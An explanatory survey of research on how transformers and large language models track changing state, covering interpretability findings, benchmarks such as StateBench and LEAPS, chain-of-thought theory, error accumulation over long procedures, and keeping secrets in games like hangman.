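The model gives each character, container and drink a mark for whether it came first or second in the story. By about layer 38 of 80, the vector at the word "coffee" contains copies of Carla's mark and her container's mark, which together work as an address, and the mark for "second drink", which is the payload. When the question names Carla and her container, the last token receives copies of the same two marks, which work as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the last token,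 which now holds the mark for "second drink" but not the word itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this mark as a new pointer to fetch "coffee".

One patching experiment replaced the last token's vector in a story whose right answer was "coffee" with the last token's vector from a different story, whose right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned there. When the swap was made after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When it was made between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither. This is hard to explain unless the vector from those layers meant "first drink".

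Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they read a story before they see the question. Working out every possible answer in advance would be wasteful, while storing facts under addresses keeps them available. The drinks in these stories never change once they are in their containers, so the experiment mainly tests recall. The closest thing to an update is a sentence like "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which gives Bob new knowledge. The evidence suggests that the model stores a mark at this sentence, which the question's tokens look back to, rather than revising what it stored about Bob.

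### The trouble with removing things

This method works well for adding an object to a box. Tang and colleagues found that the models use the same position signals for an added object as for one in the opening description, so they can find both in the same way. After a removal, the model has to avoid answering with an object that is still in the text. The models do this crudely, by marking the removed object in a way that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it came from.

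The probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased the signal at the name, the models went back to listing the object. Erasing it at the box number changed nothing, so the models did not use that signal, even though it carried more precise information. It also faded as the list of instructions grew, while the signal at the name was more stable.

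The original test could not expose this flaw because each object existed only once, so removing it from its box removed it from the story. Tang and colleagues wrote new stories in which the flaw would affect the answer, 300 of each kind. The table gives the share of stories in which the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
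| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

In the first two kinds of story, erasing the mark at the best layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures, which confirms that the mark caused much of the error. On the third kind, where the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right, erasing it helped in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures. The larger model almost always solved that kind, so this weakness varies between transformers. The two models date from 2023 and 2024.

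### Conclusions that come too late

Each lookback has to finish before the next one can start, and the entries it reads must be ready in time. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied what happens when they are not. Their main model was Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. In one test, a person holding a fishing rod sees a bank, and the model has to say whether the bank is a geographical feature and, separately, whether it is a financial institution. The model answered such pairs of questions almost perfectly, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added unrelated sentences around the clue.

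The proposed explanation is a race between two processes. As the vector at "bank" passes through the layers, it picks up information about the fishing rod and comes to represent the riverside meaning. The question's tokens pass through the same layers and read the vector at "bank". If they read it in too early a layer, the meaning they get is still ambiguous.

Several measurements fit this account. The question's attention to "bank" peaked in the middle layers, and the model's final answer became readable at around layer 20. Blocking attention to the clue about the fishing rod lowered accuracy when done in the first half of the network but made no difference when done later. The researchers also had the model describe in words what the vector at "bank" meant at each layer. The unrelated sentences made the right meaning appear at a later layer.

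In the most direct test, Lepori and colleagues copied the vector at "bank" from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run, and accuracy rose. It also rose when they kept the copied vector fixed through the layers in between, so the gain did not come from the extra processing. They tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked, which inflates the gain, but a similar search with random noise helped far less. The method is impractical as a repair because one would have to know in advance which word and layers to use.

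The meaning of "bank" never changes during the story, so the model is failing to use a conclusion rather than failing to update one. This failure matters for state tracking because a state is also a conclusion. A transformer that merges a hundred shuffles in seven rounds has the current order only after the seventh, so anything that depends on that order must happen in later layers. Some architectures avoid this problem by sending late-layer results back to the early layers of later tokens. An ordinary transformer can partly avoid it because the question's tokens can attend directly to the fishing rod instead of relying on the vector at "bank". This may be part of why the mistake has become rarer in newer models.

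### When gathering works and when it fails

A model that gathers the updates when it is asked a question tracks state in the sense used here, if it reliably answers correctly. It does not maintain a state, though, and whether that matters depends on the updates.

Gathering suits two kinds of update in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, new values and added amounts, because the model can collect everything it needs at once. Swaps are harder because they don't name the values they move. In the first section's program, the model would have to trace c back to b and then to a, and each lookup has to wait for the one before it. A long chain of swaps therefore uses up the layers unless the model has already merged some of the swaps. Li and colleagues showed that transformers can learn to merge, but left open whether language models do it when they read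 about ordinary situations.

Gathering also has to be repeated for every question, whereas a maintained state would make the contents of any box available immediately, as Tang and colleagues point out. In their tests, Llama-3.1-70B, with two worked examples in its prompt, gave the exact contents of a box in 91% of cases after one change to that box, and in 57% after seven. The model made more mistakes when there was more to gather, even though every instruction named the objects it moved and the answers could be read directly from the text.

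## How do transformers score on state-tracking tests?

The same model can score perfectly on one state-tracking test and no better than guessing on another. Much of the difference comes from the number of updates and whether the model can write out steps before it answers. Experiments on small models are easiest to interpret because researchers choose all the training data.

### How much data a transformer needs

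Failures on sequences longer than those in training might not matter in practice if the training data covered every length the model will be used on. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research, 2026) examines how much data that would take by testing models on new sequences of the same lengths as the training sequences.

Their main task was addition on a clock. The model reads a list of numbers and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 5 and the input 2 1 0 3 4, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. The researchers trained models with three kinds of signal:

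- **Answer only.** The model learns to output the final 0.
- **Written steps.** After reading the whole list, the model outputs 2 3 3 1 0 one token at a time, so it can read each total when it computes the next.
- **A label at each number.** The model has to output 2 at the first number, 3 at the second, and so on. These outputs do not become part of the input, so the model has to compute each total in one pass.

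For each setting, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which a model could learn the task. They counted a size as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs, which differed in learning rate and random starting weights, made almost no errors on new sequences. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. The table gives the number of examples that a six-layer transformer and a single-layer LSTM, an older recurrent network, needed for modulus 5 when list lengths were spread evenly from two numbers up to a maximum.

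| Model and training signal | Up to 5 numbers | Up to 20 numbers | Up to 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, answer only | 2,600 | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer, written steps | 148 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Transformer, label at each number | 671 | 2 million | not learned |
| LSTM, answer only | 387 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, written steps | 2,000 | 68,100 | 2.1 million |
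| LSTM, label at each number | 153 | 80 | 47 |

For lists of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,200 times as many examples when they had a label at each number as when they had written steps. The LSTM did best with a label at each number, and it needed fewer examples as the lists grew, since a longer list shows the same update rule more times. With written steps, it needed far more examples than the transformer, probably because it must store the whole list in a fixed-size state before writing the first total. A second recurrent network learned lists of up to 30 numbers from 1,100 examples labeled with only the answer.

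### One length at a time

The transformer learned from far fewer examples when all the lists had the same length. With a label at each number, it needed 9,200 examples for lists of exactly 20 numbers, compared with 2 million for lists of mixed lengths. With written steps, it needed 30 examples for lists of exactly 10 numbers and 34 for lists of exactly 30.

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this effect with a sharing factor,

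$$\kappa = \frac{N_2 + N_3 + \dots + N_L}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

where $N_n$ is the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed for one model to learn all lengths from 2 to $L$. If practice at one length helps with the others, $\kappa$ is greater than 1. For the transformer with written steps and lists of up to ten numbers, it was 0.28, so one model for all nine lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine separate models together. The recurrent networks had factors far above 1 when they trained on answers alone or on a label at each number. Permutation composition with five objects gave the same pattern, and so did small transformers that copied the designs of the Llama 3 and Pythia models.

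In a more direct test, the researchers filled the training set from the shortest lists upward, using every list of one length before adding any of the next. There are 2,441,400 different lists of two to nine numbers with modulus 5. To learn lists of up to ten numbers, the transformer needed 2.4 million examples, with either written steps or labels. It therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about length 10 from the shorter lists, and to have succeeded only once the training set included lists of that length. The LSTM needed 148 examples when it had a label at each number.

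Written steps may be so sensitive to list length because length affects how far back the model must attend. To write the next total, it needs the previous total, which is the token just before, and the next number in the list. That number is always the same distance back if every list has 20 numbers, but if the length varies, the distance varies too, and the model needs a more general way to locate the number.

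When every number has a label, separate solutions for each length cannot be the whole explanation. A transformer's output at the fifth number doesn't depend on whether more numbers follow, so training on lists of 20 also trains the model on every shorter length. Two million mixed examples include about 100,000 lists of 20 numbers, ten times as many as the model needed when trained only on that length. Mixing the lengths must therefore have made training harder, perhaps because fewer labels fell on the late positions within the 250,000-step limit.

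In every setting, these transformers scored at or very near chance on lists twice as long as those in training, while the recurrent networks with a label at each number were usually perfect. Addition on a clock is a soluble task, so an idealized transformer could do it at any length. The models were tiny, and large language models see far more data, but the results make it doubtful that more training examples alone will lead a transformer to a general method.

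### Shuffles in a Python session

Language models normally learn by predicting the next token of a text, without special labels. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* brings the test closer to this setting by turning shuffles into transcripts of Python sessions, such as this one:

```
>>> a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(c)
1
```

A model has to follow both swaps to predict the final 1. The researchers print only part of the state at a time, because a full printout would let the model ignore everything before it.

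The 280-million-parameter transformer that failed to learn this task had started from random weights, so the researchers also took Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model already trained on ordinary text and code, and trained it further on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, its accuracy fell quickly as the printouts became rarer, from one after every command to one after every four. When each command rearranged all five variables, the model did not learn the task.

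Recurrence alone did not solve the problem either. The recurrent network that succeeded was a version of DeltaNet, a design with a linear recurrent layer. Its update can reverse the sign of part of its state, and the same network without sign reversal did not learn the task reliably. The successful version trained on sessions with at most 64 commands and at most eight commands between printouts, but it stayed accurate on sessions with 128 commands and a printout after every 16. Each network trained on 15,000 transcripts, so the experiment does not show whether a transformer could learn the task from many more.

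### StateBench: one sequence in four versions

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the November 2026 paper that sorts updates into four levels, also introduced a test called StateBench. A model might do worse on a harder level because the problems are longer or involve more variables. To rule this out, the researchers generate each problem once, at the hardest level, and derive the three easier versions from it. For example, the original problem might start with a at 8 and b at 11, then copy b into a.

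| Level | The update becomes | Value of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `a <- 8` | 8, its starting value |
| Aperiodic | `a <- 11` | 11 |
| Soluble | `a <- a + 3` | 11 |
| General finite | `a <- b` | 11 |

In the r-trivial version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so the problem only requires recall. The other three versions end with the same values in every variable but differ in how much work the model has to do to find them.

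The problems have two to sixteen variables, plus a spare one for making swaps, and from 8 to 64,000 assignments. The longest are nearly a million tokens. Each problem comes in six wordings. One looks like program code, and four describe spreadsheet cells, cubes being painted, people moving between rooms, or colored status lights. The sixth scatters sentences about "magic numbers" through an unrelated essay, imitating RULER, an established test of recall in long texts.

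The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on up to 64,000. The transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic levels at the training lengths. Beyond those lengths, transformers without position information immediately became less accurate, while those with rotary position embeddings, a common way of marking how far apart two tokens are, stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. On general finite problems, neither kind fully learned the task, even at the training lengths.

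Models built from Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a linear recurrent layer that erases the old value stored under a key before writing the new one, did far better. They were perfect at the three easier levels up to 64,000 assignments, 250 times the longest training problem. They also learned the general finite level at the training lengths. On longer problems, the version with sign reversal stayed accurate to about ten times the training length, and the version without it failed immediately. Hybrid models, which mix attention with GDN layers, scored close to the pure GDN models. Even the best of these networks did not learn a swap rule that works at every length, although theory shows that suitable weights exist.

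Results from models trained only on state tracking may not apply to models that learn from ordinary text, so the researchers tested two open models with seven billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and its hybrid version, without any special training. The models chose among five possible final states, so guessing would score 20%. Both did well at the r-trivial level and reached about 90% at the aperiodic level. At the general finite level they did no better than guessing at any length, and neither did any of the smaller pretrained models. The hybrid had layers that can express swaps, but it evidently did not learn to use them on this task from its ordinary training.

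### Did the strongest models have room to work?

The researchers also ran StateBench on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released in September 2026. These models had to write the final state instead of choosing from five options, so guessing would almost never succeed. All four did well at the r-trivial and aperiodic levels, but at the soluble and general finite levels they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

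The paper describes them as reasoning models but doesn't report their reasoning effort or output limit, or whether they could run code. These settings greatly affect the scores. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) repeated part of the test with the same prompt and new samples from the public problems. Lee works for Attractor Dynamics and proposes a rival method, in which a model only reads the updates and a separate program applies them. The table shows how many of 30 problems each model solved, first with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, then with four times that limit and high reasoning effort, and finally with a tool for running code.

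| Model, level and input length | Solved | Stopped by the limit | Solved with the higher limit | Solved with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, soluble, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, general finite, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, soluble, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general finite, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, soluble, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
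| GPT-6 Luna, general finite, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Opus 5.5 solved every soluble problem it finished, so its misses there came from the output limit. It finished only six problems at the general finite level, too few to judge by, and got three right. The GPT-6 models usually finished but still got the answer wrong, and raising the output limit hardly helped them. With code, all three models solved most of the problems.

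If the models wrote out reasoning in the original test, as they did in Lee's, the StateBench scores are therefore weak evidence about what a transformer can compute in one pass. The TC0 argument also can't explain the failures at the soluble level, because it doesn't apply to soluble problems. A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate over many updates. A model that applies each update correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 updates in a row right and a 14% chance of getting 2,000 right. Since one wrong update can make the final state wrong, scores on long problems can fall sharply even if the model gets almost every update right.

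Some of the newest models can reliably track a thousand swaps using only written reasoning. Lee wrote five documents in which five people exchange rooms 1,000 times, in lines like "X and Y swapped rooms", and asked where everyone ended up. This is permutation composition with five objects. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and two large open models solved none. In one document everyone ended up where they had started, so answering "nobody moved" every time would have scored one out of five. Opus 5.5 used about 25,000 reasoning tokens per document, more than the output limit in the first StateBench rerun. Five documents are a small sample, but the three perfect scores show that not all current models break down on long chains of swaps.

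*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026) also limited how much the models could write, but used much longer inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. It tested models released up to the summer of 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers told the models not to use code and gave reasoning models 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. One task was a shell game on 100 tables with five cups each, in which the model had to find the balls on one table. In another, the model followed piles of coins as they grew, shrank and changed places, and in a third it tracked the open orders in a simulated market. At 512,000 tokens, the strongest models had nearly perfect recall, but on these three tasks they often did no better than simple guesses.

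In the shell game, only about one swap in a hundred involves the table in question. A model could skip the rest, but many models worked through every swap in order until they ran out of tokens. One Qwen 3.5 model was still copying out swap 817 when it hit the limit. Raising the limit on open reasoning models from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 did not help further. Open models not trained to reason often beat their reasoning versions under these limits.

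### Answering without written steps

Models that answer immediately score much lower, and their accuracy starts to fall after only a few updates. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, November 2025) tested five language models from 2023 and 2024 on short stories with up to ten updates. In one kind of story, three people stand in a line and change places. In another, they swap what they are holding (an apple, a banana or nothing). In a third, someone presses switches that turn the lights in three rooms on or off.

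Almost all the models answered correctly when the story contained no updates, so they understood the questions. The table shows how often they named the right object in the swapping story, along with the score of a rule that ignores every swap and answers from the starting situation.

| Model | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 45% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 58% | 38% | 24% |
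| Llama 3 70B, told to reason first | 100% | 72% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignoring the swaps | 35% | 40% | 37% | 34% |

Each score comes from about 50 stories, so differences of a few points mean little. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B did no better after three swaps than the rule that ignores the swaps. GPT-4o wrote out the steps even when it wasn't told to reason, which made it seem to track the state without reasoning. Its answers grew longer with the number of updates, almost as strongly as when the researchers told it to reason. A test of one-pass ability therefore has to prevent the model from writing anything before the answer.

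Lee found the same weakness in Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model, by giving it two shuffles of five objects and asking for the resulting order. Without visible reasoning, the model mostly repeated the second shuffle and got 3 of 100 problems right. When it wrote out the steps, it got 96 of 100 right. Combining two shuffles takes a single round of merging, so a lack of depth can't explain the failure. The model apparently never learned to combine them without writing out the steps.

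Rezaee and colleagues also replaced the swaps in the line story with moves such as "5 units to the left". The models did better, even though these updates require arithmetic. In their reasoning, the models added up each person's moves separately. As the four-level hierarchy suggests, this shortcut works for added amounts but not for swaps, which involve two people at once.

### Do these tests measure format?

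A model may fail a state-tracking test because the problem is written in an unfamiliar format, so its score in a single format can badly understate its ability. In StateBench, small pretrained models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems written in the style of RULER but close to guessing on the same problems written in the style of a spreadsheet. Seven-billion-parameter models also did better on long problems in the RULER style.

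Format doesn't explain the main results, though. For the pretrained models, the researchers reported the best score from any of the six wordings, and even that was no better than guessing at the general finite level. The frontier models did well at the two easier levels at lengths where they failed the harder ones.

Lee separated reading from tracking more directly by asking GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna only to list the pair who changed rooms in each line, in chunks of 50 lines. They made no mistakes in any of the 1,000-swap documents. Both models could read every update, but neither had solved any of these documents on its own because they failed to combine the updates.

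Badly designed questions can also make a test too easy. Rezaee and colleagues expected accuracy to fall when they increased the number of people in the line from three to five, but it did not. With five people, more of the questions were about two people whose relative order had not changed, so a model could answer from the original order. Yen and colleagues had a similar problem while designing their coin task. They were adding and removing coins equally often, so guessing that each pile still had its original size worked very well, and they had to change the odds of adding or removing coins for each pile.

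Another objection is that shell games and random swaps have little to do with real work. Two groups have built tests from real records. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses ten million real chess games to test whether a model can give the exact position after a series of moves. Two of the LEAPS tasks use changes to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In one, the model sees the original files and a long series of edits and has to write out a few lines as they stand after the last edit. In the other, it has to find two consecutive edits that are in the wrong order.

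Yen and colleagues compared how 23 models ranked on all of their tasks with inputs of 96,000 tokens. Most of the state-tracking tasks, including the one with edited files, ranked the models in moderately similar ways, but the shell game had little correlation with any other task. This suggests that skill at following cups is a poor predictor of skill at following code. However, many models were close to guessing on the shell game, and chance largely decides the ranking when most scores are that low.

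Synthetic tests also avoid a difficulty found in real records, which don't always state every update in full. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* makes this point about code. A real program may swap two values only if a random number is below one half, or it may call an outside service whose reply the reader never sees. The reader then has to track several possible states and their probabilities, and rule some out when a later printout contradicts them.

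Lee found a related problem in public records from software projects, where a comment such as "moving this to the next release" announces a change without naming the new value. GPT-6.1 Terra read whole records and recovered the recorded value for 9.6% of 500 such comments. A method that guessed from how often each value occurs in similar projects was right in 61% of cases, so most of the difficulty lay in knowing each project's conventions. In a test of long conversations, Terra correctly answered 94.7% of 150 questions about the current state of things, although it had failed on all five documents with 1,000 room swaps. A poor score on long chains of swaps therefore does not show that a model loses track of ordinary conversations.

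## Does writing out intermediate steps solve the problem?

Some models can follow a thousand swaps if they write out their reasoning, whereas a model that answers at once may fail after two or three. Writing helps because each token adds a full pass through the layers, and every layer in later passes can use the late-layer results of earlier ones. A model with 40 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 40,000 layers of work in sequence.

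### What the proofs establish

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can, provided it first writes about $T$ tokens. The proof uses one token for each gate. Attention fetches the gate's inputs from the original text or earlier tokens, and the feedforward network applies AND, OR or NOT. The new token can then be an input to later gates, so the transformer can simulate a very deep circuit without adding layers.

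A model can track shuffles of five objects by writing the order after each shuffle and combining it with the next shuffle in the input. One written step per shuffle is enough at any length, but without written steps, no fixed number of layers is enough for every length if TC0 ≠ NC1. In the experiments that accompany the proof, small transformers that answered directly mostly did no better than guessing on this problem.

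*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a transformer can carry out $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. Together, the two papers show how the computational power of a fixed-depth transformer grows with the number of tokens it writes about an input of $n$ tokens.

| Written tokens | What the transformer can compute |
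|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | Any system with a finite number of states, including shuffles of five objects |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short chain adds nothing because a circuit can try every possible version at once. If each token is a yes or a no, a chain of $\log_2 n$ tokens has only $n$ versions. A separate part of the circuit checks whether the model would have written each version, and only one passes.

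These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The construction by Li and colleagues also allows different weights for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealized form of attention. With no limit on how many tokens they write, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

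### How short can the reasoning be?

Extra tokens could help just by giving the model more time to compute, whatever they contain. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task*. The models learned to combine up to 128 shuffles of five objects, chosen from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and to write the combined result after each shuffle. They were 100% accurate at every length. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Guessing gives 1.7%, so the whole gain on this task came from the content of the steps.

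Other models had to give the running result in a single pass. They tracked about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight. These limits hardly changed when the input grew longer.

He and colleagues also trained models to write only every $k$-th result, so that each step had to cover $k$ shuffles. None of these models learned to do better than guessing. This failure is not theoretically inevitable, because combining two shuffles takes only one round of merging. It looks like another case where a method exists but training does not find it.

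In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied how many tokens a transformer must in principle write to solve a problem. They used a simplified model of a transformer in which each new token can depend on only a few earlier tokens and a short summary of the rest. To decide whether a list contains more ones than zeros, this model must write a number of tokens proportional to the list's length. The proof constructs pairs of lists that have different answers but look identical to the model at every step.

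Following a chain of pointers can take far fewer tokens. If a list maps each number to another number, a model needs to write only ten tokens to find where ten hops lead, however long the list is. Tracing one variable through a program is similar, so the number of tokens needed should depend mainly on how often the value moves between variables.

Such lower bounds depend on their assumptions. Threshold gates can compare the numbers of ones and zeros in constant depth, so a transformer with enough precision may not need the extra tokens for this task. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers whose attention heads each read only the best-matching token. Tomlinson and colleagues report that these transformers need a number of steps proportional to the input's length even for parity, such as working out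 whether a light is on after a series of flips.

Tomlinson and colleagues also ran three such problems on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost always right, and its token use rose roughly in proportion to problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the problems with 101 items. On two of the three problems, GPT-5.2 could reach near-perfect accuracy at that size with about 200 words of visible steps, so models often write more than they need.

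### The cost of tracking five variables

Suppose a program has five variables and 1,000 updates, and the model needs three tokens to write a variable's name, its value and a separator. The length of the written reasoning then depends on how much of the state the model repeats.

| What the model writes after each update | Tokens per update | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 15 | 15,000 |
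| The two variables that a swap changed | 6 | 6,000 |
| The one variable that an assignment changed | 3 | 3,000 |

If the model rewrites the full state at each step, the last line holds every variable's current value. If it writes only the changes, a variable's current value may be hundreds of lines back, and the model must find the latest of several entries for it. Writing a full copy after every 50 updates would shorten the search and add only 300 tokens.

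Claude Opus 5.5 used about 25,000 tokens on each of Lee's documents, which also had five people and 1,000 swaps. That is about 25 tokens per swap, so it was probably often restating the whole arrangement or checking its work.

The computing cost rises faster than the number of tokens because each new token compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens. With $N$ input tokens and $R$ written ones, each attention head makes about

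$$NR + \frac{R^2}{2}$$

comparisons while the model writes. If the program is 10,000 tokens long, this comes to 262 million comparisons for the full rewrite and 35 million for a record of single changes. The full rewrite uses five times as many tokens but costs about 7.6 times as much.

Rewriting the full state is impractical when the state is large. With 500 variables, it would take 1.5 million tokens, while recording each change would still take 3,000.

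### Errors over many steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how long models can carry out a simple procedure when the prompt supplies the plan and all the facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common words. At each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must add their numbers to a running total.

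If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it completes $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. That probability falls to one half after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time reaches 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time reaches 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

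Sinha and colleagues first gave open models one word per turn and had them answer with only the total. Almost all were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Larger models generally went more turns before making an error.

The models also became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with mixtures of right and wrong totals. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, including the larger models. The score checked only whether the latest update was correct, so an inherited error did not count as a new mistake. The models may have made more mistakes because language models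 tend to continue patterns in their context, even patterns of errors.

Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could handle in one turn. Without it, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add lists of up to 120 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, and GPT-5 up to 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The task is easier than tracking swaps because a model can add the numbers in any order, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could do the steps in parallel.

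Newer experiments use updates that depend on one another. In *When Context Changes* (2026), models read long histories of operations that rearranged items, and only some of the operations took effect. Claude Opus 4.8, allowed up to 128,000 tokens of output, worked out the final state in 12 of 17 cases. When the prompt gave the current state, the model answered all 17 correctly.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's open gpt-oss model had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a message, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. It could track the state to the end if the software kept its reasoning in the context between calls. Without the earlier reasoning, its success rate fell sharply. When the software moved the same text into the model's visible messages, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. It probably depended on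 the format it knew from training as well as on the information in the text.

Writing out reasoning does not guarantee the right action either. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to work out whether a setting was on or off after a series of switches. When the number of switches was odd, writing out reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 28% to 77% but left another's at 56%. Giving Qwen3-8B reasoning written for the opposite setting changed which files it moved.

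Arithmetic errors explain only some of the failures. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a study of 15 models, found that failures often coincided with skipped steps, missing answers and inconsistent intermediate values. *LEAD* (2026) found that separating a long procedure into isolated steps improved reliability more than shortening the context. In the tests in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), an explicit written counter stayed correct.

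### Secrets outside the conversation

Written reasoning can serve as memory only while it remains in the model's context. Some chat systems discard it after each answer, so on the next turn the model has access only to the public conversation. This makes it hard for the model to host a game in which it must remember a secret.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that an agent restricted to the public conversation cannot keep a secret and answer consistently with it. Suppose a hangman board shows "_ A _ E", and both GAME and LATE still fit. If the player guesses M, the right answer is yes for GAME and no for LATE. The agent has only the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its answer cannot be right for both words.

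The theorem is too strong as worded, because an agent that always chooses GAME could keep other words possible and still answer consistently. The proof works if the secret can differ between two games with the same conversation, which is what players normally expect. The cache does not help with this kind of secret because, as Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, it is a fixed function of the tokens, so a random choice that never became a token does not affect it.

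An agent without a secret can still avoid contradicting itself. It can work out which secrets fit all its earlier answers, pick one at random, and answer as if that had been the secret from the start. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that a player cannot tell such an agent from an honest host by the outcomes of the games.

Gemini 3's fast mode did not meet this standard in Mozer and colleagues' number-guessing game, described in the first section, because no number was consistent with all its answers.

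Baldelli and colleagues designed a test that can also catch an agent that improvises consistently. After four turns, they copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch they ask the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they ask whether it is a particular word, drawn from five that fit the conversation. The model passes if it confirms only the word it revealed. An improviser is likely to fail because it makes a new choice in each branch. In a second task, the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness, and a simulated medical student asks about symptoms.

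The proposed remedy is a short set of private notes that the model updates each turn and the software adds to its next prompt. The table shows the share of 50 games that two open models passed with different kinds of memory.

| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 120B, hangman | Qwen3 235B, hangman | GPT-OSS 120B, patient | Qwen3 235B, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 12% | 12% | 26% | 14% |
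| Mem0, a system that retrieves stored facts | 6% | 8% | 50% | 18% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82% | 98% | 54% | 82% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 98% | 100% | 96% | 56% |

The notes usually stayed under 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as much context. The notes worked best when the software made the model update them at fixed points, but they did not help every model. Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the patient games with notes, and it often revealed the illness during the conversation.

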